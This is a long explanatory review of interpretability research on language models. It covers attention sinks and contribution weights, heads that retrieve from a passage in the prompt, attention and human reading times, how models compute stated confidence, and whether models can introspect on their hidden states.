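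They also shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in the layers that had sinks. The model predicted text steadily worse as the vector shrank, which is evidence that sinks are not inert. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that sinks cancel the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens. If so, a sink would pass on little information of its own but would affect how much comes through from other tokens.

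### Weighing tokens by what they contribute

To take these effects into account, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how much of an attention layer's output comes from each token. Writing $\tilde v_j$ for the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, they define the contribution weight of token $j$ as

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

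A token's contribution thus depends on its attention weight, on the size of its value vector, and on whether that vector points in the same direction as the output. Within a single head, the contribution weights add up to 1, and some can be negative. In the example with a weight of 0.6 on the sink, the sink contributes −0.3 to an output of 0.5, so its contribution weight is −0.6. The other token has an attention weight of only 0.4 but a contribution weight of 1.6. (For a layer with several heads, $o_i$ is their combined output, and the contribution weights add up to 1 across all heads and positions.)

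In Llama 3.1, the attention weight alone explained 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution and 45% for later tokens. Multiplying the attention weight by the cosine raised the figure for later tokens to 83%. A contribution weight is by definition the product of all three factors, so these figures show how much each factor varies in practice but are not independent evidence that the measure is right.

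The researchers ran such a test. They ranked the tokens in a text by attention weight, by contribution weight and by two measures in between, then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens by setting their value vectors to zero. If a measure is good, removing the highest-ranked tokens should make the model much worse at predicting text, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens should hardly matter. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of texts, contribution weights did best at every removal rate. Attention weights alone did worst. Accounting for the size of the value vectors helped, and accounting for their direction helped more. The main comparison left the sinks in place, because removing them does enough damage to obscure the effect of removing other tokens.

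Contribution weights are therefore a better guide than attention weights to which tokens a model depends on. But they measure a token's share of a layer's output, and that output may have little to do with the answer we are studying. A token could account for most of the layer's output without favouring "David" over "Quentin".

### Finding the heads that retrieve from the prompt

Researchers often test context retrieval by planting a short passage in a long, unrelated text and asking the model a question about the passage, which is known as a needle-in-a-haystack test. Wenhao Wu and colleagues used this test to identify "retrieval heads". Under their method, an attention head's score rises when the token it attends to most is inside the planted passage and matches the token the model writes next. The method works well when the model copies its answer word for word.

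A score that credits an attention head only for attending to the token the model writes works less well when the model has to interpret the passage. Suppose the passage states that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and pass on information that makes "Yuki" more probable. The head would get no credit, because the model writes "Yuki" and not "Eiffel Tower".

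Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead score a head by how much it adds to the logit of the correct answer, using the quantity $\phi$ defined above. They add up the contributions from the passage and subtract what a stretch of the same length elsewhere would contribute on average. For a passage of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, the score for one answer token is

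$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{passage}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{passage}} \phi_j$$

For example, if a passage of 20 tokens contributes 1.2 to the logit and the other 980 tokens contribute 4.9 in total, the second term is 4.9 × 20/980 = 0.1 and the head scores 1.1. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position scores 0. Gema and colleagues average the scores over many questions that the model answered well.

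To test whether the model needs the highest-scoring heads, they disabled them by replacing each head's query with an average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the current question. They did this in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 800 new questions that required interpretation. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3 8B, were as follows:

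| How the researchers chose the 50 disabled heads | Overlap with the correct answers |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Token matching, on questions with literal answers | 0.292 |
| Token matching, on questions requiring interpretation | 0.337 |
| Attention to the passage minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Logit contribution from the passage minus elsewhere | 0.000 |

With random heads disabled, the overlap ranged from 0.358 to 0.402. Disabling the top 50 heads by logit contribution reduced it to nearly zero in five of the six models.

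The comparison with attention alone is the most informative because it uses the same subtraction and leaves out only what the head passes on. Attention alone did about as well in two of the six models and better in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where it reduced the overlap to 0.118 after 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for logit contributions. We can therefore use attention weights to find retrieval heads quite well if we compare the passage with the rest of the text. Measuring what the heads pass on mainly makes the method more reliable across models.

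The method selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so disabling them should make that answer less likely whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that strongly raise the answer's logit, but do so mostly from positions outside the passage. This had no more effect than disabling random heads, so it seems to matter that the contribution comes from the passage.

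Disabling the same 50 heads in Qwen3 8B also lowered accuracy on two other tests that require a model to combine information from a long text, from 0.55 to 0.08 on the first and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the second. Results for other models were less consistent. On the first test, the heads found by token matching mattered more in both Gemma models and in OLMo 3.1.

These experiments are good evidence that the selected heads, as a group, are needed for context retrieval, but weaker evidence about any single head. When the researchers used activation patching to look for important heads in two of the models, only two or three of the top ten heads it found were also in the top ten by logit contribution. The method also requires knowing the right answer and where the passage is, so it is better suited to studying a model than to finding out where an unknown answer came from.

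### Recall from weights

In the opening example, the model could have answered "David Fincher" without the article, because the fact was probably in its training data. We can't tell from attention to the name in the article which source the model used. A more direct test is to change the article so that it names Sofia Coppola. The article determined the answer if the model switches to "Sofia Coppola". If it still answers "David Fincher", the name in the article did not determine the answer, even if several heads attended to it. Researchers can also block attention to chosen positions, which has been useful in research on stated confidence.

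When there is no article, the director's name isn't in the prompt, so no head can attend to it. The model has to supply the name from its parameters, often through its feed-forward layers. Mor Geva and colleagues described these layers as a kind of memory, in which one part responds to patterns that recur in text and another part then makes related words more probable. A feed-forward layer has no attention weights, so a heat map can't show what it adds. The map may show strong attention to "Fight Club", but it would look much the same if the model moved information about the film's title to the end of the question and then failed to recall the director.

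Gema and colleagues found that disabling the heads that scored highest by logit contribution left accuracy close to normal on simple arithmetic, popular trivia and questions such as which country Paris is in. So the heads a model needs to use a passage are largely different from the ones it needs to recall facts, though attention may still play a role in recall.

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, argue that attention plays an important role in retrieval. They start from the psychological principle that people recall something more easily when the current cues overlap with those present when they learned it. In their account, attention in a language model works similarly. Queries and keys match cues, which are mostly distinctive keywords, and values hold the content.

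Their first experiment used pairs of prompts with similar structure but different expected answers. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other:

| What the researchers replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Values | The model gave the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model |
| Keys | The model gave its original answer in only about 30% to 40% of cases, but did not switch to the other answer |
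| Keys and values | The model gave the other prompt's answer every time |

Changing only the values was often enough to change the answer, which supports the distinction between where a head draws from and what it passes on. This result is weaker evidence that attention layers store facts. A model computes its value vectors from hidden states to which earlier feed-forward layers have already added information, so the values may carry a fact that the model retrieved elsewhere.

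In the second experiment, Dinh and colleagues used passages from well-known books that the models could continue word for word. They chose 20 keywords for each book, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and set the keys of these words to zero. In most models they did this in only one to four heads. This generally reduced verbatim recall more than zeroing the keys of as many random words, although there was little difference in the two Llama 2 models. The result was clearest in OLMo 2, where they changed every head. Recall dropped sharply with the keywords and hardly at all with random words.

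Setting the keywords' keys to zero removes their match with the query, so it is a reasonable way to test whether the match matters. The keywords can still receive attention, because a key of zero produces a score of zero, which the softmax function turns into a positive weight. Dinh and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe the intervention as equivalent to stopping all attention to the keywords.

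If they are right, attention weights give some evidence about recall, but only about what cued it. Strong attention to "caterpillar" might show that the word helped the model continue the passage, but it wouldn't show what the model recalled or whether it recalled anything correctly.

### Attention and human reading times

Psycholinguists use attention weights to study how people read. According to one influential theory, readers often have to retrieve an earlier word from memory, such as the subject when they reach a verb, and similar words in between interfere with this. Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis noticed a resemblance to attention, which also matches a query against many candidates at once. They proposed that spread-out attention corresponds to interference, and measured the spread with attention entropy. This is calculated like semantic entropy, but with attention weights in place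 of the shares of different answers. With logarithms to base 2, two weights of 0.5 have an entropy of 1, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.47. If the theory is right, people should read more slowly at words where the entropy is high.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested whether attention entropy in the smallest GPT-2 model predicts how long people take to read each word. They corrected entropy for the length of the preceding text and the size of the value vectors. In data from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with reading times about 6.9 milliseconds longer, compared with 2.6 milliseconds for surprisal, the negative log probability of the word. In eye-tracking data from readers of newspaper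 editorials, however, entropy had no significant effect. A measure of how much attention shifts from one word to the next predicted reading times in both datasets.

Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, give an example where attention entropy and surprisal predict reading difficulty at different words. People read "called" more slowly in "the firemen that the residents called" than in "the firemen that called the residents". In the model they studied, attention entropy at this verb was higher in the first phrase, while surprisal was about the same in both. The start of "the residents" is also harder to read in the first phrase, but only surprisal predicted that difficulty.

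But entropy was unreliable in ordinary texts. Higher entropy went with longer reading times in one set of data and with shorter ones in another. Higher uncorrected entropy in GPT-2's last layer went with shorter times on the stories Oh and Schuler had used, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Dotlačil and Takmaz prefer a measure called energy, which takes into account how well the keys match the query on average. The softmax function discards this information, so good and bad matches can produce the same weights. At one of the two layers they examined, energy predicted both difficulties in the sentences about the firemen and went with longer reading times in all three sets of reading data.

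All of this is evidence about human readers. A correlation between GPT-2's attention and human reading times may support a theory of human memory, but it doesn't show that the attention weights reveal what GPT-2 retrieved. A measure can predict reading times poorly and still describe the model accurately. As Dotlačil and Takmaz note, larger transformers predict reading times less well, but the surprisal of a large model is just as accurate a record of its own output probabilities. To find out whether attention entropy measures interference inside GPT-2, researchers would have to change where its heads attend and check whether its predictions get worse.

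## Confidence stated in words or numbers

Researchers have run this kind of intervention on stated confidence. Suppose a model names David Fincher as the director of Fight Club and then states a confidence of 90%. There are three competing accounts of where the 90% comes from.

According to the imitation account, the model states the confidence that a person would probably state in the same context. People who name the director of a famous film usually sound sure, so the model would give a high number regardless of how well it has learned the fact.

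According to the first-order account, the stated confidence reflects the strength of the signal that produced the answer. In a language model, that signal is the token probabilities, so the stated number should rise and fall with the probability of the answer "David Fincher".

According to the second-order account, the model evaluates its answer separately, using information beyond what it used to produce the answer. The terms "first-order" and "second-order" come from research on human and animal decisions. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw argued that a second-order system, unlike a purely first-order one, can notice a mistake after making it. In a first-order system, confidence and choice depend on the same signal, so a signal strong enough to produce a wrong answer also produces high confidence in that answer.

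| Account | What should predict the stated number | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The topic and wording, and how people talk about such things | Rewording the prompt |
| First-order | The token probabilities of the answer | Altering the state that produces the answer |
| Second-order | How well the answer fits the question, beyond its token probabilities | Altering a state that forms once the answer is there |

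More than one account may be partly right. An internal evaluation could determine which answers a model states with more confidence, while human habits of speech could determine how high its stated confidence is overall.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these accounts mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The model first answered trivia questions. It then received a second prompt containing the question, its answer, a line break and a request to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. The scale had ten steps, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the model wrote its rating after a final colon. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.71.

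The line break is useful because it comes before the request for confidence, so if the hidden state there contains information about confidence, the model computed it before processing the request. The alternative is that the model computes its confidence only at the final colon, by attending to the question and answer.

The researchers first tried steering Gemma's stated confidence with a vector built from 25 questions where it had rated its answer "Almost certain" and 25 where it had chosen "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector couldn't reflect only the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the vector at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

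They then used activation patching. They replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about the answer from Gemma's input, and its confidence fell to the lowest step. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token brought back none.

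The state at the line break might still represent the answer itself instead of confidence in it. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues moved the state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence answer, and a state from a high-confidence question raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The recipient's question and answer stayed the same, so the transferred state represented confidence at least partly.

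Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked route | Share of ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | About 10%, the same as a control | None |
| From the line break to the final colon | About 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% | 22 to 28 |

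The order of the layers suggests that the model first gathers information from the answer at the line break, then retrieves it from there at the final colon several layers later.

This is good evidence that Gemma computes some of its confidence before anybody asks for it, but probably not all. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the line break and the final colon, and these tokens can also attend to the answer. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. Restoring the line break's access reduced this only to 40%. Some of the remaining information may normally reach the rating through instruction tokens, by which point the model has already read the request. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored confidence as the dominant route but not the only one.

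Interventions at the line break also worked with a scale from 0 to 100, on mathematics problems, and in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The results were less clear in Magistral Small, which reasons before answering. Moving or restoring the state at the line break changed the model's confidence, but replacing that state with an average did not, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information.

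### How much the token probabilities explain

When Gemma answered and rated a question in the same run, the average log probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. It explained 8.4% when Gemma rated the answer in a separate run. Six summary statistics of the log probabilities, including the minimum and the first token's value, together explained 10.0%. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

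This is strong evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which the model bases its confidence on the probability of its exact words. A broader version could still be true. The probability of "David Fincher" doesn't include the probabilities of "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher", and the model might base its confidence on the total for all three. The analysis also tested only for linear relationships. Gemma's ratings in the two runs had a correlation of only 0.63, so some of the variation may be noise that no measure of the answer could explain.

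The interventions are harder to reconcile with the first-order account. If stated confidence repeated the probabilities of the first answer token, it should have changed when the hidden state that produces them, at the last position before the answer, was altered. Steering, patching and averaging at that position had no effect on stated confidence, but the same interventions at the line break changed it on the same questions.

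The results thus suggest that Gemma separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. They do not show that it evaluates the answer as its own, because Gemma read the answer as text in the prompt, and the same words would have produced the same hidden states if a person had written them.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A stated number would be of less interest if it had no connection to anything else the model did. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such a connection in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and used them in four phases:

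| Phase | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose an answer, then rate it in a separate prompt | Two measures of confidence, taken before the model could decline to answer |
| 2 | The same questions with a fifth option, to abstain | Models abstained more often where phase 1 confidence was low |
| 3 | As in phase 2, with steering (500 questions, Gemma only) | Abstention ranged from 66.5% to 7.0% |
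| 4 | Answer only if confidence is above a given threshold, from 0% to 100% | Abstention rose with the threshold and fell with phase 1 confidence |

The two measures were the ten-step rating and the probability of the chosen option in phase 1. The researchers computed this probability at a temperature they had picked to make it well calibrated on another 1,000 questions. This token confidence is closer to a first-order signal than the rating is.

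In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. A 0.1 increase in token confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the probability of abstaining. Token confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text.

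Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions in phase 3. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of the effect of steering came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

These percentages are less informative than they look. The steering vector came from contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were closer, so it may partly be a vector for choosing the fifth option. The "confidence shift" measure also includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The experiment is convincing evidence that something in these hidden states controls abstention, but less convincing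 evidence that it is confidence in the answer.

Phase 4 showed that the models can take an explicit threshold into account, but only roughly. When GPT-4o's token confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%. The instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it.

Stated confidence and token confidence each helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the other. For GPT-4o in phase 2, the statistical model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit where higher is better, was 0.153 with token confidence, 0.148 with stated confidence and 0.215 with both. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.32 to 0.43.

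### Two signals or two noisy readings of one

Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a second-order evaluation alongside the first-order signal, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove there is one. A simpler explanation is that stated confidence and token confidence are two noisy measures of one quantity. Two imprecise thermometers on the same wall will each help to predict whether people outside are wearing coats, even after we account for the other, because their errors differ. Stated and token confidence also have different sources of error, since the token measure depends on the order of the options and the rating has only ten steps.

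The researchers tested whether stated confidence and token confidence have a common source by training linear probes on Gemma's hidden state at the last position before its answer in phase 1. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token confidence. Adding either measure to the hidden state barely improved the prediction of the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal signal.

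This hidden state should contain information about token confidence, since the model computes the token probabilities from it. The result for stated confidence is more interesting, because the model wrote that rating later, after a different prompt. But probes can decode several unrelated quantities from one hidden state, so these results are compatible with either one rich signal or several separate signals in that state.

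The position also differs from that in the trivia experiments, where the state just before the answer contained much less information about stated confidence than the state just after it. The question format probably explains the difference. A multiple-choice prompt shows the model all the candidate answers before it chooses, so it can begin to evaluate them earlier.

This internal signal did not predict well whether Gemma's answers were correct. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same position had an AUC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token confidence. The probe also added nothing to the two confidence measures in predicting abstention. Gemma's decisions seem to have followed its confidence rather than hidden knowledge of which answers were right.

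### Why studies disagree about the better measure

Researchers have disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure. Katherine Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated, while Ni and colleagues found token probability better on less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the result can depend on where researchers read the token probability.

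They tested five open models on four sets of questions, which gives 20 comparisons. A single prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then kept the answer, the stated number and the mark for correctness fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. (To correct for length, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities.) The averages were as follows:

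| Measure | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token probability does in the second row but worse in the third, even though the answers in both rows are the same. The AUC for token probability was higher after the original prompt in all 20 comparisons. In 8 of them, which of the two measures was better also changed, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

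The average calibration error hardly changed because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The average token probability was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt. The low probabilities gave lower calibration error for models that got few answers right, and the high probabilities mostly did so for models that got many right. The prompt also changed which measure had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 comparisons.

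An instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, removed most of the gap in AUC. If we only ask who directed Fight Club, a chat model may well begin "Fight Club was directed by", which leaves little probability for an answer that begins with "David". If we ask for a short guess, "David" is a natural first word. The probability after the question alone therefore probably measures, in part, how likely the model is to answer in a full sentence.

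Researchers can also change the result by correcting one measure and not the other. The abstention study gives figures for both measures before and after correction:

| Model | Calibration error, stated (raw → corrected) | Calibration error, token (raw → corrected) | AUC, stated | AUC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 → 0.02 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 → below 0.01 | 0.26 → 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
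| DeepSeek 671B | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.19 → below 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability in three of the four models when we compare the raw scores, and it is also better calibrated when we correct both. Token probabilities are better calibrated in all four models if we correct only them, as the main analysis did. Token probability has the higher AUC throughout, and the corrections barely affect this because they keep the scores in the same order. How much higher is less certain, because Kumaran and colleagues report AUCs of 0.81 to 0.90 for the same token measure where they describe how they chose the temperature.

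Anyone who claims that one measure of confidence is "better" needs to specify whether they mean calibration or discrimination, which prompt preceded the answer, and whether anyone adjusted the scores. Calibration error is easier to correct afterwards than poor discrimination. The AUC, which measures discrimination, usually matters more for deciding which answers to check.

### Overconfidence and answers near the maximum

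Stated confidence is often too high, and it often hardly varies. Magistral Small rated about 92% of its trivia answers "Almost certain". Too little variation and too high an average are separate faults, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each get seven of ten questions right:

| Model | Stated for right answers | Stated for wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
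| A | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 1 |

Model A has the lower calibration error, but its confidence ratings are useless for finding its mistakes. Model B's ratings can be used to find all of its mistakes, and they only need a different scale to correct their calibration.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. They compared each model's stated confidence, a rating from 0 to 10, with the token probability of the option it chose. When they averaged the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between the two measures was 0.48. Across individual questions, it averaged only 0.135. Models that state high confidence overall thus tend to have high token probabilities overall, but the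 confidence a model states for a single answer tells us little about that answer's token probability.

Lack of variation seems to account for much of this. Smaller base models often gave a rating of 8 or 10 whatever the question. Larger base models varied their ratings more, and those ratings correlated more closely with token probability. In many instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities were nearly all close to 1. A low correlation in such a model is weak evidence that the ratings come from a separate evaluation, because two scores that barely vary can't correlate strongly even if they have the same source.

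Instruction tuning raised the average calibration error of the ratings from 0.191 to 0.287. Their average correlation with token probability rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.172, but this could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also added criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to the prompt, which could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities. The imitation account predicts this sensitivity to tone, so imitation may partly explain how high the ratings are overall, even if an internal evaluation determines some of their order.

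Developers can also train a model to state accurate confidence. One way is to penalise the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), as the Brier score does. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, while stating 30% gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

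*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that training a model to state its confidence accurately can improve calibration. But the model may achieve this without assessing each answer, by learning to lower all its numbers or to give each topic a number that matches its usual accuracy there. If the AUC also rises among questions on the same topic and of similar difficulty, the training has probably taught the model to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers could also repeat the swap experiment before and after training to see whether the stated number has come to depend more on the state at the line break.

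### Whether a causal link makes the number accurate

One objection to the causal experiments is that they test the wrong relation. The swap experiment connects Gemma's rating to an internal state, but users care about how the rating relates to the truth. Similarly, a fuel gauge may follow the float in the tank perfectly and still mislead the driver if the float sits at the wrong height.

The objection is correct. The stated number is accurate only if it tracks the internal signal and the signal tracks correctness. The evidence that the signal tracks correctness is much weaker. The AUC of 0.59 in the abstention study comes from hard questions with plausible wrong options, and Gemma's ratings did better on trivia, with an AUC of 0.71. But even at 0.71, if we ignore ties, the wrong answer gets the higher rating in nearly three of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

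Kim and Kang also tested the evaluation directly by replacing the model's answer with one they supplied. The stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, changed with how a correct answer was written, and favoured the model's own wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. People also tend to become more confident in an option once they have chosen it, so this kind of bias doesn't rule out a real second-order evaluation.

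The causal link matters for improving the ratings. If a rating reflected only the topic and the way people talk, we could never learn more by rescaling it than we could from the topic itself. A rating that depends on an evaluation of the particular answer contains some information about that answer, and a correction fitted on past questions can turn it into a usable probability. The correction lowered GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.27 to below 0.01, but the AUC was still only 0.55, so the corrected ratings were little better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

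## Whether a model can observe its own internal states

Gemma's confidence ratings depended on one of its hidden states, but this doesn't mean Gemma observed anything about itself. Anyone who reads the same question and answer can also judge whether the answer is right. If a model can introspect, or observe and report its own internal states, its reports should draw on something an outsider can't get from the text. Researchers disagree about what else to require.

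### Weaker and stronger definitions

The weakest requirement is accuracy, meaning that a model's report about itself is true. A model can meet it without observing anything. For example, a chat model may correctly call itself a transformer because its developers trained it to.

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan use a stronger definition of introspection, which requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. One of their examples was a model that correctly judged its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that the model was judging by the style of the sentence, as Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) recount in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Across the temperature settings tested, the model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence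 and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model uses information that an observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. In their version, the model must learn about its state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

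Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the model must also represent its own first-order processing. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses its hidden states to do so, but nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to that between ordinary computer programs, which use the values in memory, and "reflective" programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

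To see how far apart these conditions are, we can apply them to an example from the same paper, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a limit:

| Condition | Does the rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, if alterations push the size above the limit and little else does |
| Causal dependence | Yes, because a smaller hidden state would not trigger the message |
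| Privileged access | Yes, because the size of the hidden state doesn't appear in the text |
| Second-order computation | No, because the rule responds to a number without representing it as a fact about its own processing |

The rule works like the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends as it warms. The bending reliably indicates the temperature, but we can explain the strip's behavior without supposing that it represents temperature. A language model could contain a similar mechanism, so accurate reports alone can't show that it introspects in the strong sense.

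Singh and colleagues suggest what would be better evidence that a state represents "my processing is abnormal." The state should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and later processing should use it, for instance to make an answer more cautious. It should also respond to the alteration itself and not just to its usual sign, so a hidden state that is large for some other reason shouldn't trigger it. They admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

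Singh and colleagues may also set a higher standard than people meet. On some philosophical accounts, we learn about our own minds by the same kind of inference we use to understand other people. Singh and colleagues accept that this sort of self-knowledge is easier to attain, but they criticize the claim that models have a special capacity to inspect their hidden states.

### Predicting one's own answers

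Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to information about its own behaviour. They fine-tuned one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

A model could predict its own answers better than another model can by simulating itself, as Singh and colleagues point out. Suppose we ask a model for the last letter of the name it would give if asked for a film director. The model might compute "David Fincher", as it usually would, and then find that the last letter is "r". Another model would compute its own answer, perhaps "Sofia Coppola", and get the letter wrong. The first model would satisfy privileged access, but it would not need to represent anything about its own processing, because the letter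 is a property of the answer.

Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models about language and found no evidence that they had privileged access to their own probabilities. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of a similar model. If a model's judgements had a correlation of 0.6 with its own probabilities, 0.6 with those of a near-identical model and 0.4 with those of an unrelated one, a comparison with only the unrelated model would wrongly suggest privileged access. Including the near-identical model would show that the higher correlation comes from similarity.

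Both results can hold because the tasks are different. A model can predict its own answer by running the computation that would produce it. It can judge whether a sentence is grammatical from what it has learned about grammar, without consulting the sentence's probability, and similar models will have learned much the same. Binder and colleagues also trained their models for self-prediction. But the argument from similarity weakens their result too, since the other model might have predicted the first one's answers better if the two had been more alike.

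Lindsey (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this ability doesn't require awareness of their own processing. He would call it self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to internal states.

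### Labels derived from hidden states

Li Ji-An and colleagues tested models' access to their internal states more directly by asking them to report where their hidden states lay along a chosen direction. They used sentences about everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, and trained a probe on a model's hidden states to tell the wrong actions from the rest. They then used the probe's output to give each sentence one of two labels. The model saw labelled sentences in its prompt and had to label new ones. In another version, the labels came from a principal component, a direction along which the hidden states vary a lot.

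The models did better than chance, but the labels came from hidden states computed from the sentences, so a model might have predicted the labels just from which sentences described bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues checked this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was still a real property of the hidden states, but it no longer matched an obvious difference in meaning. Accuracy for both the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 dropped nearly to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

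Simple classifiers trained only on the input embeddings, averaged over each sentence, predicted the labels based on principal components as well as the language models did, or better. Labels meant to capture a model's beliefs had the same problem.

The experiments therefore don't establish that the models have privileged access, but they don't rule it out either. The shuffled labels are a severe test, because a model could have access to states that matter for its normal processing without having access to an arbitrary direction.

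### Neurofeedback

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can control their hidden states. The idea comes from neurofeedback, in which people see a score based on their brain activity and try to raise it without knowing how the score works. The models had to write a sentence that matched one of the two labels, and the probe's output shifted in the right direction. But a model that has seen the examples can shift the output just by writing about somebody being kind.

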